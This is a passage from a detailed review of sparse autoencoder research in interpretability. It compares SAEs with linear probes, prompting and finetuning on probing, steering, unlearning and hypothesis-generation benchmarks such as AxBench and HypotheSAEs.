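A linear probe doesn't always do at least as well, because it can't use all the information in an activation. Suppose a two-dimensional activation holds three features with directions $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $C = (-0.5, -0.87)$. If A is present at strength 0.3 and B at strength 1, the activation is $(-0.2, 0.87)$. A probe along A's direction gives −0.2, which is lower than the 0 it gives when nothing is present, so it misses A. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because the three directions add up to zero. Any probe that scores A positively must score B or C negatively, so a strong B or C can hide a weak A. But the only way to build this activation from at most two of the features with positive strengths is 0.3 of A and 1 of B, so an algorithm that searches for this combination finds A.

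Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this idea with artificial activations that had more features than dimensions. The label was whether one chosen feature exceeded 0.5. The OOD test used combinations of features that they had left out of the training data. They gave the true feature directions to FISTA, an algorithm that runs a new search for each activation to find a few directions that add up to it. A probe on FISTA's output had an OOD accuracy of about 0.97, whether there were 50 features or 10,000.

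When the method had to learn the directions itself, it still beat the linear probe by 0.92 to 0.83 with up to 500 features. With many more features, it learned poor directions and fell behind. Trained SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size. Replacing their encoders with FISTA while keeping their learned directions didn't help, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the directions were the main problem.

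A perfect decomposition can therefore beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data when the label is a single feature and the features interfere strongly. But the decomposition in this experiment came from a search, while an SAE's encoder makes only one pass. In the example with A, B and C, a ReLU latent for A would fail to detect it for the same reason a linear probe does. With real models the advantage was small. On eight text datasets with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with learned directions averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 95.6 for the linear probe and 94.6 for a TopK SAE. None of these datasets tested new combinations of concepts.

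Where interference does little harm, a perfect SAE has almost no room to improve on a linear probe. In *SynthSAEBench*, where each label is a true feature, the linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.9999. A perfect SAE could have had a higher F1 score, but it could hardly have ranked the examples better.

Sparse probing measures decomposition to some extent, which counts against the strongest version of Marks's objection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each label was one feature or a combination of two or three, because he assumed that a human concept such as "the letter L" may be two features in the model, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. SAEs whose directions were closer to the true feature directions tended to get higher probing scores. The rank correlation was 0.82 with 16 latents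 and labels that combined features the SAE was wide enough to learn with features it was too narrow to learn.

But probing scores stopped rising long before the SAEs were perfect. On single-feature labels, almost every SAE was over 99 percent accurate with 16 latents, although the average match between an SAE's directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79 (1 is perfect). So a low probing score is some evidence of a bad decomposition, but we can't conclude much from a high one. Chanin compared SAEs with one another and not with linear probes, so his results don't show whether the best of them would have won DeepMind's test.

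### Nanda's reply and DeepMind's four explanations

Nanda told Marks that he would have been happy with an SAE probe that nearly matched the linear probe. A large gap, he argued, meant that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, either because the model doesn't really have a concept of harmful intent or because the SAE was bad. If the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests.

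This is a reasonable standard for a tool, but it differs from Marks's. If the model has no single concept of harmful intent, an SAE without a latent for it describes the model correctly but doesn't give users the detector they wanted.

Smith and colleagues offered four explanations of their own result, and they differ in how far they blame the SAE:

| Possible explanation | Would it count against SAEs? |
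|---|---|
| Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Not as decompositions, since a perfect SAE could lose too, but it would limit their use for finding concepts people want |
| The concept is simple, but the SAE learned its parts uncleanly | Yes, against current SAEs |
| The SAE has no latents for some of the directions that matter | Yes, against current SAEs |
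| The SAE represents spurious patterns as well as it represents the true signal | No, but someone would have to discard the spurious latents |

The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. They thought better training might fix unclean or missing latents, and saw the first explanation as the one that would suggest a fundamental problem with the method. Marks's argument implies the opposite, because under that explanation the SAE may have worked as intended. The team also considered that harmful intent might be a fuzzy concept that depends on the labellers' values, but then it would be surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.

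One of DeepMind's measurements helps separate these explanations. A perfect SAE reconstructs the activation exactly, so a linear probe on the reconstruction would do as well as one on the original. In DeepMind's test, the probe on the reconstruction did worse on out-of-distribution data, even after the SAE was finetuned on chat data, because the SAE had discarded useful information. The probe could use every latent, so a label spread over many concepts or a mismatch between human and model concepts can't explain the drop in performance. Finetuning also improved the best single latent, which suggests that the original SAE had learned the relevant concepts poorly.

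So Marks's argument defends SAEs in principle better than it defends the ones researchers tested. An SAE that loses to a linear probe may still decompose activations well, but there is direct evidence that current SAEs decompose them badly. In an experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

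This argument also means accepting that someone who has good labelled examples and only wants a detector should normally train a linear probe, even if a perfect SAE is available. Marks didn't dispute this. He doesn't consider a linear probe to be interpretability when it's used only as a classifier, and he thought that losing to such a simple method should almost always make people think interpretability as a whole is less needed. That conclusion doesn't single out SAEs, but it is worse for the field.

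### Choosing latents by their meaning

Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents available to a probe and accept or reject each one by its meaning, as his own group had done to remove a gender cue from a classifier. A linear probe offers no such list to choose from. He expected this to matter most when the labelled data can't separate two explanations. For example, a model that gives its own best answer and a model that gives the answer a person believes behave identically whenever the two answers agree. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise in practice if researchers put serious effort into collecting data.

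Among the probing studies, the experiment closest to this test is by Kantamneni and colleagues, who dropped the latents whose descriptions a language model had ranked least relevant. The model, OpenAI's o1, was told how the out-of-distribution data would differ and instructed to mark down latents that looked spurious for that reason. Pruning still gave only small gains on two of the three tasks.

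These small gains are weak evidence against Marks's proposal. The ranking model could choose only among eight latents that the group had already picked by their average activations on the training data, so it couldn't select a better latent from elsewhere in the SAE. It also had to rely on the descriptions, so it ranked the "living room" latent first, as a person probably would have, although that latent missed the French examples. Descriptions can also make a useful latent look irrelevant. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone choosing by meaning would have rejected it.

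Smith and colleagues had in effect already rejected some latents based on their meaning when they used those latents to clean their data, but the cleaner data also helped the linear probe. To test Marks's proposal, researchers would have to leave the flaws in the data and let a person correct for them only by choosing latents.

Automating such a test is difficult. A benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal, based on the method Marks's group used, trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. An automatic rule chooses these latents, so nobody judges what they mean. Chanin tested a perfect SAE built from the true features, and it scored below 11 of his 35 trained SAEs at the standard setting of ten latents.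 When the benchmark switched off 50 or more, SAEs closer to the true features tended to score worse, and he advised researchers to stop using it.

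## Can sparse autoencoders steer a model as well as simpler methods?

A probe only reads a model's activations, but researchers also hoped to use latents to change what a model writes. They do this by adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. A latent that works well in a probe may steer badly, because a direction can reliably indicate that a concept is present and still have little effect when added. Poor steering results were among DeepMind's reasons for cutting back its SAE research. Defenders of SAEs mainly reply that those experiments steered with the wrong latents.

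### How steering works

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic researchers strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and the model's answers turned towards the bridge. To do the same for another concept, a researcher picks a latent $i$ whose description matches it and adds the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the latent's highest recorded activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor, which sets the strength. A variant called clamping fixes the latent's activation at a value $c$, reconstructs the model's activation $x$, and adds back the reconstruction error. The other latents' contributions cancel out, which leaves $x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$. So clamping also moves $x$ along $d_i$, by an amount that depends on how active the latent already was.

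If the push is too weak, nothing happens, and if it is too strong, the text falls apart. The usual way to score the result is to have a language model rate each steered text 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the user's instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

It also runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any rating is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) includes some typical cases. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, a model asked to translate "good evening" into French answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its score is $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. With a "China" latent turned up, a model asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, gave a guide to Beijing. That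 answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, so its score is 0.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used this score in *AxBench* to compare SAEs with a wide range of other methods. They ran the comparison on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Their 500 concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a matching latent, at least according to the latent's description.

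For each concept they built 144 training examples. Half were answers that a language model wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers without it. At their stated price per example, this costs less than a cent per concept. They then tested each steered model on 10 instructions at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to score it.

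The main methods they compared with SAEs were:

- prompting, where a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes in front of the user's request
- LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains small additions to the model's weights
- LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations instead
- difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and steers with the result
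- a linear probe, whose weights serve as the steering direction
- ReFT-r1, their own method, which learns one direction for detecting and steering together

They also tried ignoring the descriptions and picking the SAE latent that best separated the labelled examples. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
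| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs were far worse at steering than prompting and finetuning. Prompting beat them on 94.5 percent of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. Difference-in-means, which needs only a subtraction, beat them on 58.7 percent. The larger model followed prompts better, and prompting scored about 1.07 on it and about 0.7 on the smaller one, but SAEs scored no better on the larger model.

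The detection results suggest that many descriptions were wrong. Each concept came from a latent's description, but those latents detected their concepts with an AUROC of only 0.695. Choosing the latents that best fitted the labelled examples raised this to 0.917, barely above the 0.914 of a classifier that just counts words. Wu and colleagues conceded that the poor SAE results partly reflect the limits of auto-interpretation, which tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

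But better detection didn't improve steering. The latents that Wu and colleagues chose with labels steered slightly worse than the ones they chose by description. The linear probe was one of the worst ways to steer, even though it was among the best detectors. If the SAE results are due to a bad choice of latents, choosing the latents that detect best wouldn't fix them.

### Removing knowledge

Steering can also push a model away from a subject. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about topics such as bioweapons and virology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the first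 model.

One latent in the first model responded to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the latent to zero wherever it was active, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The probability fell only when they forced the latent down to between −10 and −15, and at around −20 the model put almost all its probability on a wrong answer. The latent's highest activation on web text was 2.6, so changing the answer took an intervention far larger than the latent's normal activity. This is a problem for the idea that a latent holds a piece of knowledge that someone could simply delete.

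For the main comparison, they chose latents that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia text, and clamped 10, 20 or 50 of them to negative values. The alternative was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which finetunes the model to disturb its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on other text. Both methods could remove a similar amount of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but seemed to do less damage to its predictions of ordinary web text. RMU also had a side effect, since one of the finetuned models chose option A on 62 percent of the questions.

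Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAE training or the intervention method would have to change a great deal for this to work. They also noted that their method leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, so it could only protect a model that outsiders can't modify.

Other groups continued to develop unlearning methods that use SAEs. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claims success in its title, and *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using SAEs to guide changes to a model's internal representations. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) propose further methods. To overturn the 2024 result, a method has to remove as much knowledge as finetuning does, with fewer side effects.

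### Latents that read and latents that write

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench steered with latents that were unlikely to affect the output. The paper separates latents that mostly respond to patterns in the input from those that mostly influence the next word.

To tell them apart, they apply the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the latent should promote. A latent's input score is the share of the tokens it responds to most strongly that are also in this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with the latent turned up by a factor of 10 and find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$,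 and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, they compute

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. When the token ranks near the top, the score is roughly the probability that the model now gives it. This takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU and needs no examples of the concept.

Two latents from Gemma-2-2B show the difference. One, at layer 8, responds to words like "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strengths did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the last word had been "primary". Another, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". When steered with it at the right strength, the model continued "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

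Latents rarely scored high on both measures. In a random sample of 100 latents per layer, input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third. Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model and dropped latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
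| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came before they filtered anything. Filtering raised their own unfiltered score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. They suggest that their higher unfiltered score is due to different instructions or an unstable judge, and they did use a different judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

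The order of averaging could also contribute. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each text, while Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test texts. For example, if one fluent text follows the instruction but ignores the concept, and another contains the concept but ignores the instruction, each has an overall score of 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, so the score is $3/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2$. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it helps most when steering increases the concept rating at the expense of relevance. This difference therefore favours the SAE in the comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1, whose scores come from AxBench.

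The filtered score also averages only over concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the scores for other methods include all 500 concepts. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of the latents in Arad and colleagues' own sample. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent fails has to find another latent or use another method. The result shows that the output score picks out latents that steer better, but it doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards most concepts.

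Later work also found that latents vary greatly in how well they steer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of latents that did not respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7 percent at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46 percent at layer 36. Choosing a late layer therefore does not ensure good steering, even if output scores tend to be higher there.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

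People who steer with SAEs often assume that a latent they can understand is also useful for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 90 SAEs, which they trained on three language models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with an auto-interpretation score and steering with the AxBench score.

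Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the SAEs' ranking by interpretability agrees with their ranking by steering performance. It is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable one also steered better, minus the share in which it didn't. The result was 0.298, so the two rankings agreed on about 65 percent of pairs. Interpretability therefore predicts steering performance only weakly. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with $\tau = 0.54$ at an L0 of about 50, and disappeared in the densest ones.

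Wang and colleagues also proposed their own way to pick latents, which measures how much turning up a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Unlike the output score, it doesn't check which tokens the latent promotes. They used the same number of latents for both selection methods:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
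| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

This supports Arad's claim better than Arad's own AxBench comparison does, because the same group scored the latents with and without the filter, and filtering by output score raised the average by 70 to 80 percent on all three models. The further gain from the new method is less certain. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52 percent, but the averages in the table give gains of 41, 37 and 13 percent. They also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept whichever steered best, which tends to inflate a method's results.

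They then reported that the link between interpretability and steering vanished after selection. But they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. An SAE that starts with a low score can more easily gain a large percentage, and less interpretable SAEs tended to start lower. So interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help, but the most interpretable SAEs could still be the best ones to steer with.

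### The 2026 reply

The most direct answer to AxBench is *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026), which claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the published descriptions of the latents were the problem, so they replaced them with labels written by people.

Their labels came from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag their own posts. For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in a post on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored every pairing of a latent and a tag by

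$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count correct detections, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss. This favours latents that are active almost only on posts with the tag, even if they miss many of those posts. They dropped tags with too few posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

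They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 with SAEs that had about 131,000 latents and an L0 of only 10 or 11. They had tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fair test. For several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model. Prompting still steered better, and it too improved with the new labels, which were simpler than the old descriptions.

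The paper's title therefore overstates its results. Jørgensen and Hansen reran only prompting and the original SAE method, and took the other baselines' scores from AxBench, which used different concepts. They write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so choosing the strength per concept can't explain the improvement. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't get the latents to steer well.

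The LoRA score they matched may also understate how well LoRA can steer. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a LoRA with a carefully chosen learning rate scored 0.914 on the AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B, where the original LoRA had scored about 0.64. Prompting is also no longer the best method on every part of the benchmark, since *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that editing activations to imitate a prompt's effect beat prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models. That method doesn't use an SAE, so the result suggests that activation steering in general can compete with prompting, but it doesn't support steering with SAE latents.

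Jørgensen and Hansen also found mistakes by the AxBench judge. When a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, for example, the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. They had a small group of Danish students rate some texts too. The students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear sign that the judge was biased.

They still don't recommend steering with latents in products and call it a form of "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is more useful in research, because if steering with a latent makes a model write about dinosaurs, that latent probably has something to do with dinosaurs.

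### Does the recovery depend on labels?

SAEs are appealing because they learn latents without labels, so it matters how much of the improvement in steering comes from adding labels. Arad and Wang improved steering without labelled examples of any concept. Their methods find latents that affect the model's output, but a user who wants a particular concept still has to find its latent, usually from the latent's description, and AxBench showed that these descriptions are unreliable.

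Jørgensen and Hansen's method works mainly because of its labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. When they went back to the old descriptions, the latents their method had selected still steered better than random ones, so matching latents to tags finds latents that steer well as well as giving them better names. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents with labels didn't help. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues needed a latent for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and ignore tags that no latent fitted.

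Labelled data may also help when combined with SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose them. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's often steered about as well, which suggests that a concept's effect is divided among several latents. Finding them this way requires a probe, which needs labelled data.

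So the claim that SAEs learn usable steering directions without labels has held up, at least for some latents. The evidence doesn't support the further claim that SAEs let people steer towards a chosen concept without labels. Prompting also needs no labelled examples when the concept is known in advance. A researcher could also use the Stack Exchange tags to compute a difference-in-means direction or train a LoRA for each topic, then keep only the topics where it works best. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't try this, so it's unclear whether their latents would still match LoRA if both methods had the same labels and the same freedom to choose.

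## Can supervised methods replace unsupervised discovery?

In the probing and steering tests, researchers chose a concept first and then measured how well each method could detect it or bring it out. Peng and colleagues argue that this explains why SAEs lost. They think SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified. Linear probes can't do that, but other unsupervised methods can also look for such concepts, and SAEs have a much smaller lead over some of them.

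### Concepts as inputs and outputs

Peng and colleagues sort published results on SAEs by whether the concept of interest is an input to the task or an output. For example, the concept is an input when the task is to detect whether a text mentions dogs, make a model less sycophantic, or remove its knowledge of bioweapons, and an output when the task is to find out what makes people click on a headline. They find the well-known failures of SAEs in the first group and the successes in the second, which includes generating hypotheses from text and tracing how a model plans a rhyme.

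A linear probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label texts for a concept they haven't thought of. A researcher could train a probe on the outcome instead, such as which headline got more clicks. That probe might predict clicks well, but its long list of weights wouldn't show what the popular headlines have in common.

Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery, because once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can check the concept on the data and ignore the latent. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 headlines express surprise. These beat a rival headline 60 percent of the time, and the others do so 50 percent of the time. A latent for surprise is active on 50 of the 100 and on no other headlines, so as a detector it misses half the cases. But the headlines where it is active win 60 percent of the time and the rest win about 50.5 percent,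 a gap of 9.5 points, close to the true gap of 10. A language model can then mark all 1,000 headlines for surprise and recover the full 10 points.

This check exposes bad suggestions, but it can't supply a concept that no latent suggested. If a general latent doesn't activate because more specific ones activate in its place, the researcher may never learn of the general concept. The check also relies on the language model marking the texts correctly.

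### From headlines to hypotheses

Peng and colleagues' main evidence is their own method, HypotheSAEs. The same five people presented it as Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. One of their datasets came from the website Upworthy, which showed its visitors different headlines for the same article at random and recorded the clicks. The task was to explain which of two headlines got the higher click rate. Movva and colleagues used 8,800 examples for training and 1,000 for validation, and held back 4,400 for the final test. The method has five steps:

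1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each headline into a vector of 1,536 numbers.
2. A TopK SAE with roughly a thousand latents learns to rebuild these vectors. It sees no click data.
3. A regression predicts clicks from the latents, with a penalty that sets most of their weights to zero. Movva and colleagues adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain.
4. GPT-4o compares ten headlines on which a latent is strongly active with ten on which it is weakly active, and describes what sets the first group apart. It does this three times. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, tries out each description on 200 headlines, and the most accurate one becomes the hypothesis.
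5. GPT-4o-mini marks every held-out headline for each of the 20 concepts. A new regression then tests which of these marks predict clicks when all 20 are considered together.

The last step doesn't use the latents, so a hypothesis passes only if the written concept predicts clicks on new headlines. Movva and colleagues also tightened the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 because they tested 20 hypotheses at once.

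Fifteen of the 20 hypotheses passed. Headlines got more clicks if they mentioned surprise, shock or photographs, or described embarrassing situations. They got fewer if they asked the reader a question or described something that helped a community. Each concept alone was a weak predictor, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, and all 20 together reached 0.69.

Movva and colleagues also proved a result that explains when a predictive latent leads to a predictive description. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active on a text and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text contains the described concept. If $Y$ is the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, the separation score $S(Z)$ is the size of the difference between the average of $Y$ when $Z = 1$ and when $Z = 0$. Then

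$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\ \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Precision here is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. If the description fits the latent perfectly, the right-hand side is zero and the two scores are equal.

In practice the guarantee is weak. The descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.84. If precision and recall are both 0.84, and the latent and the concept are each absent from 95 percent of texts, their separation scores can differ by up to 0.17. All but one of the successful headline hypotheses had a separation score of 0.16 or less, so for latents of that strength the bound doesn't guarantee that the concept has any separation at all. The actual difference can be much smaller than this worst case. For the invented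 surprise latent that misses half its headlines, the bound is 0.56 and the actual difference is 0.005. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the held-out test.

### How much of the lead comes from the SAE

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other ways of getting hypotheses from labelled texts:

- BERTopic, a topic model, groups similar embeddings into clusters. A language model names the clusters that predict the outcome.
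- NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, has a language model describe its hidden units, and keeps descriptions that improve the prediction.
- HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, asks it for hypotheses, and asks again using the examples that the first hypotheses got wrong.

Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for headlines, for the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and for the party of speakers in the US Congress. The table shows how many passed the held-out test and what each method cost to run on the speeches.

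| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs had 45 successes out of 60, and NLParam came second with 24. Three researchers also rated the successful hypotheses for headlines and speeches. By majority vote, they found 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs both helpful and easy to interpret, while BERTopic came second with 7.

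The cost difference comes from how often each method uses a language model. An SAE computes all its latents in one cheap pass over a text. HypotheSAEs needs $20 \times 3 \times 200 = 12{,}000$ judgments from GPT-4o-mini to choose its descriptions, however many texts there are. NLParam and HypoGeniC need a judgment on every training text for each concept they consider. Movva and colleagues gave these two methods up to 50 times the money and time HypotheSAEs used, but still had to limit them to 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches.

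The lists of hypotheses are more alike than you would expect from the counts. NLParam also found that surprise increased clicks, and both NLParam and HypoGeniC found that rhetorical questions reduced them. So other methods can find surprise, which Peng and colleagues use as their example of an unknown concept. On headlines, the SAE's advantage was that it found more separate hypotheses. HypoGeniC was also at a disadvantage because it proposes hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini by default, while the other methods used the larger GPT-4o. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger language model would have proposed.

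The best evidence for the SAE itself comes from replacing it and leaving the other steps of HypotheSAEs unchanged. Movva and colleagues tried three replacements: selecting 20 entries directly from the embeddings, selecting from the embeddings' 256 main directions of variation, and training a supervised network with 20 hidden units to predict the outcome. The best replacement produced 30 successful hypotheses out of 60. The descriptions of SAE latents were also more accurate, with an average F1 of 0.84 against 0.64 for the supervised network, the best replacement on this measure.

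So supervised learning can replace part of the discovery process when there is an outcome to learn from. The best version without an SAE beat all three published rivals, so some of HypotheSAEs' lead over them comes from how it selects and names units. The gain from 30 to 45 comes from the SAE. Movva and colleagues attribute it to latents that each represent one specific concept, since the hidden units that the latents replaced tended to get generic and overlapping descriptions.

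HypotheSAEs has a smaller lead when the right answers are topics. In another test, Movva and colleagues marked bills in Congress as positive if they belonged to one of the five most common topics in the collection, then asked each method to recover those topics. Hypotheses from HypotheSAEs matched the human labels with an average F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for BERTopic. GPT-4o judged the BERTopic hypotheses closer in wording to the true topics. A topic model takes little compute and seems almost as good here, but it did badly on headlines, where clicks probably depend more on style than on subject.

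Movva and colleagues then looked for findings that earlier research had missed. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy had listed 300 short phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speakers. Counts of those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 successful hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of them still helped predict party after controlling for the phrase counts. The hypotheses were also easier to understand. For example, the list only links the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats, while the corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies.

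### Wider uses

Other researchers have adapted the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that a researcher can hold other variables fixed, for example to find concepts in restaurant reviews that predict ratings among restaurants with similar prices. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on a separate collection of texts to generate many hypotheses, then applies formal statistical tests designed for large numbers of them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for signs of AI-written text that were not known in advance, then builds classifiers from them.

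In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to seven datasets of human preferences. In this kind of data, which developers use to train chat models, people choose the better of two answers. The method identifies which preferences a dataset could reveal and which ones the raters actually showed. The difference matters because if paired answers never differ in politeness, for example, their ratings can't show whether people prefer it. Peng and colleagues report that the analysis found that toxic answers often won and answers stressing environmental sustainability often lost. A developer who checked only for familiar biases, such as a preference for long answers, might have missed both.

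### A toolkit for comparing texts

In December 2025, Jiang, Sun and colleagues extended the approach to several kinds of text analysis in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They pass each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and keep the highest activation of each of 65,536 SAE latents. A forum post about the project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, compares the latents to tags on the text. The reader can be a different model from the one that wrote the text, so the method also works on models whose internals are secret.

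To compare two chat models, Jiang and colleagues count how often each latent is active in each model's answers, then relabel the 200 latents whose frequencies differ most. A language model summarises these as at most ten hypotheses, and a language-model judge checks each one against the answers. The researchers found, for instance, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than other leading models, by 20 percentage points. When a riddle mentioned only a carton of eggs but asked how many had left a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket.

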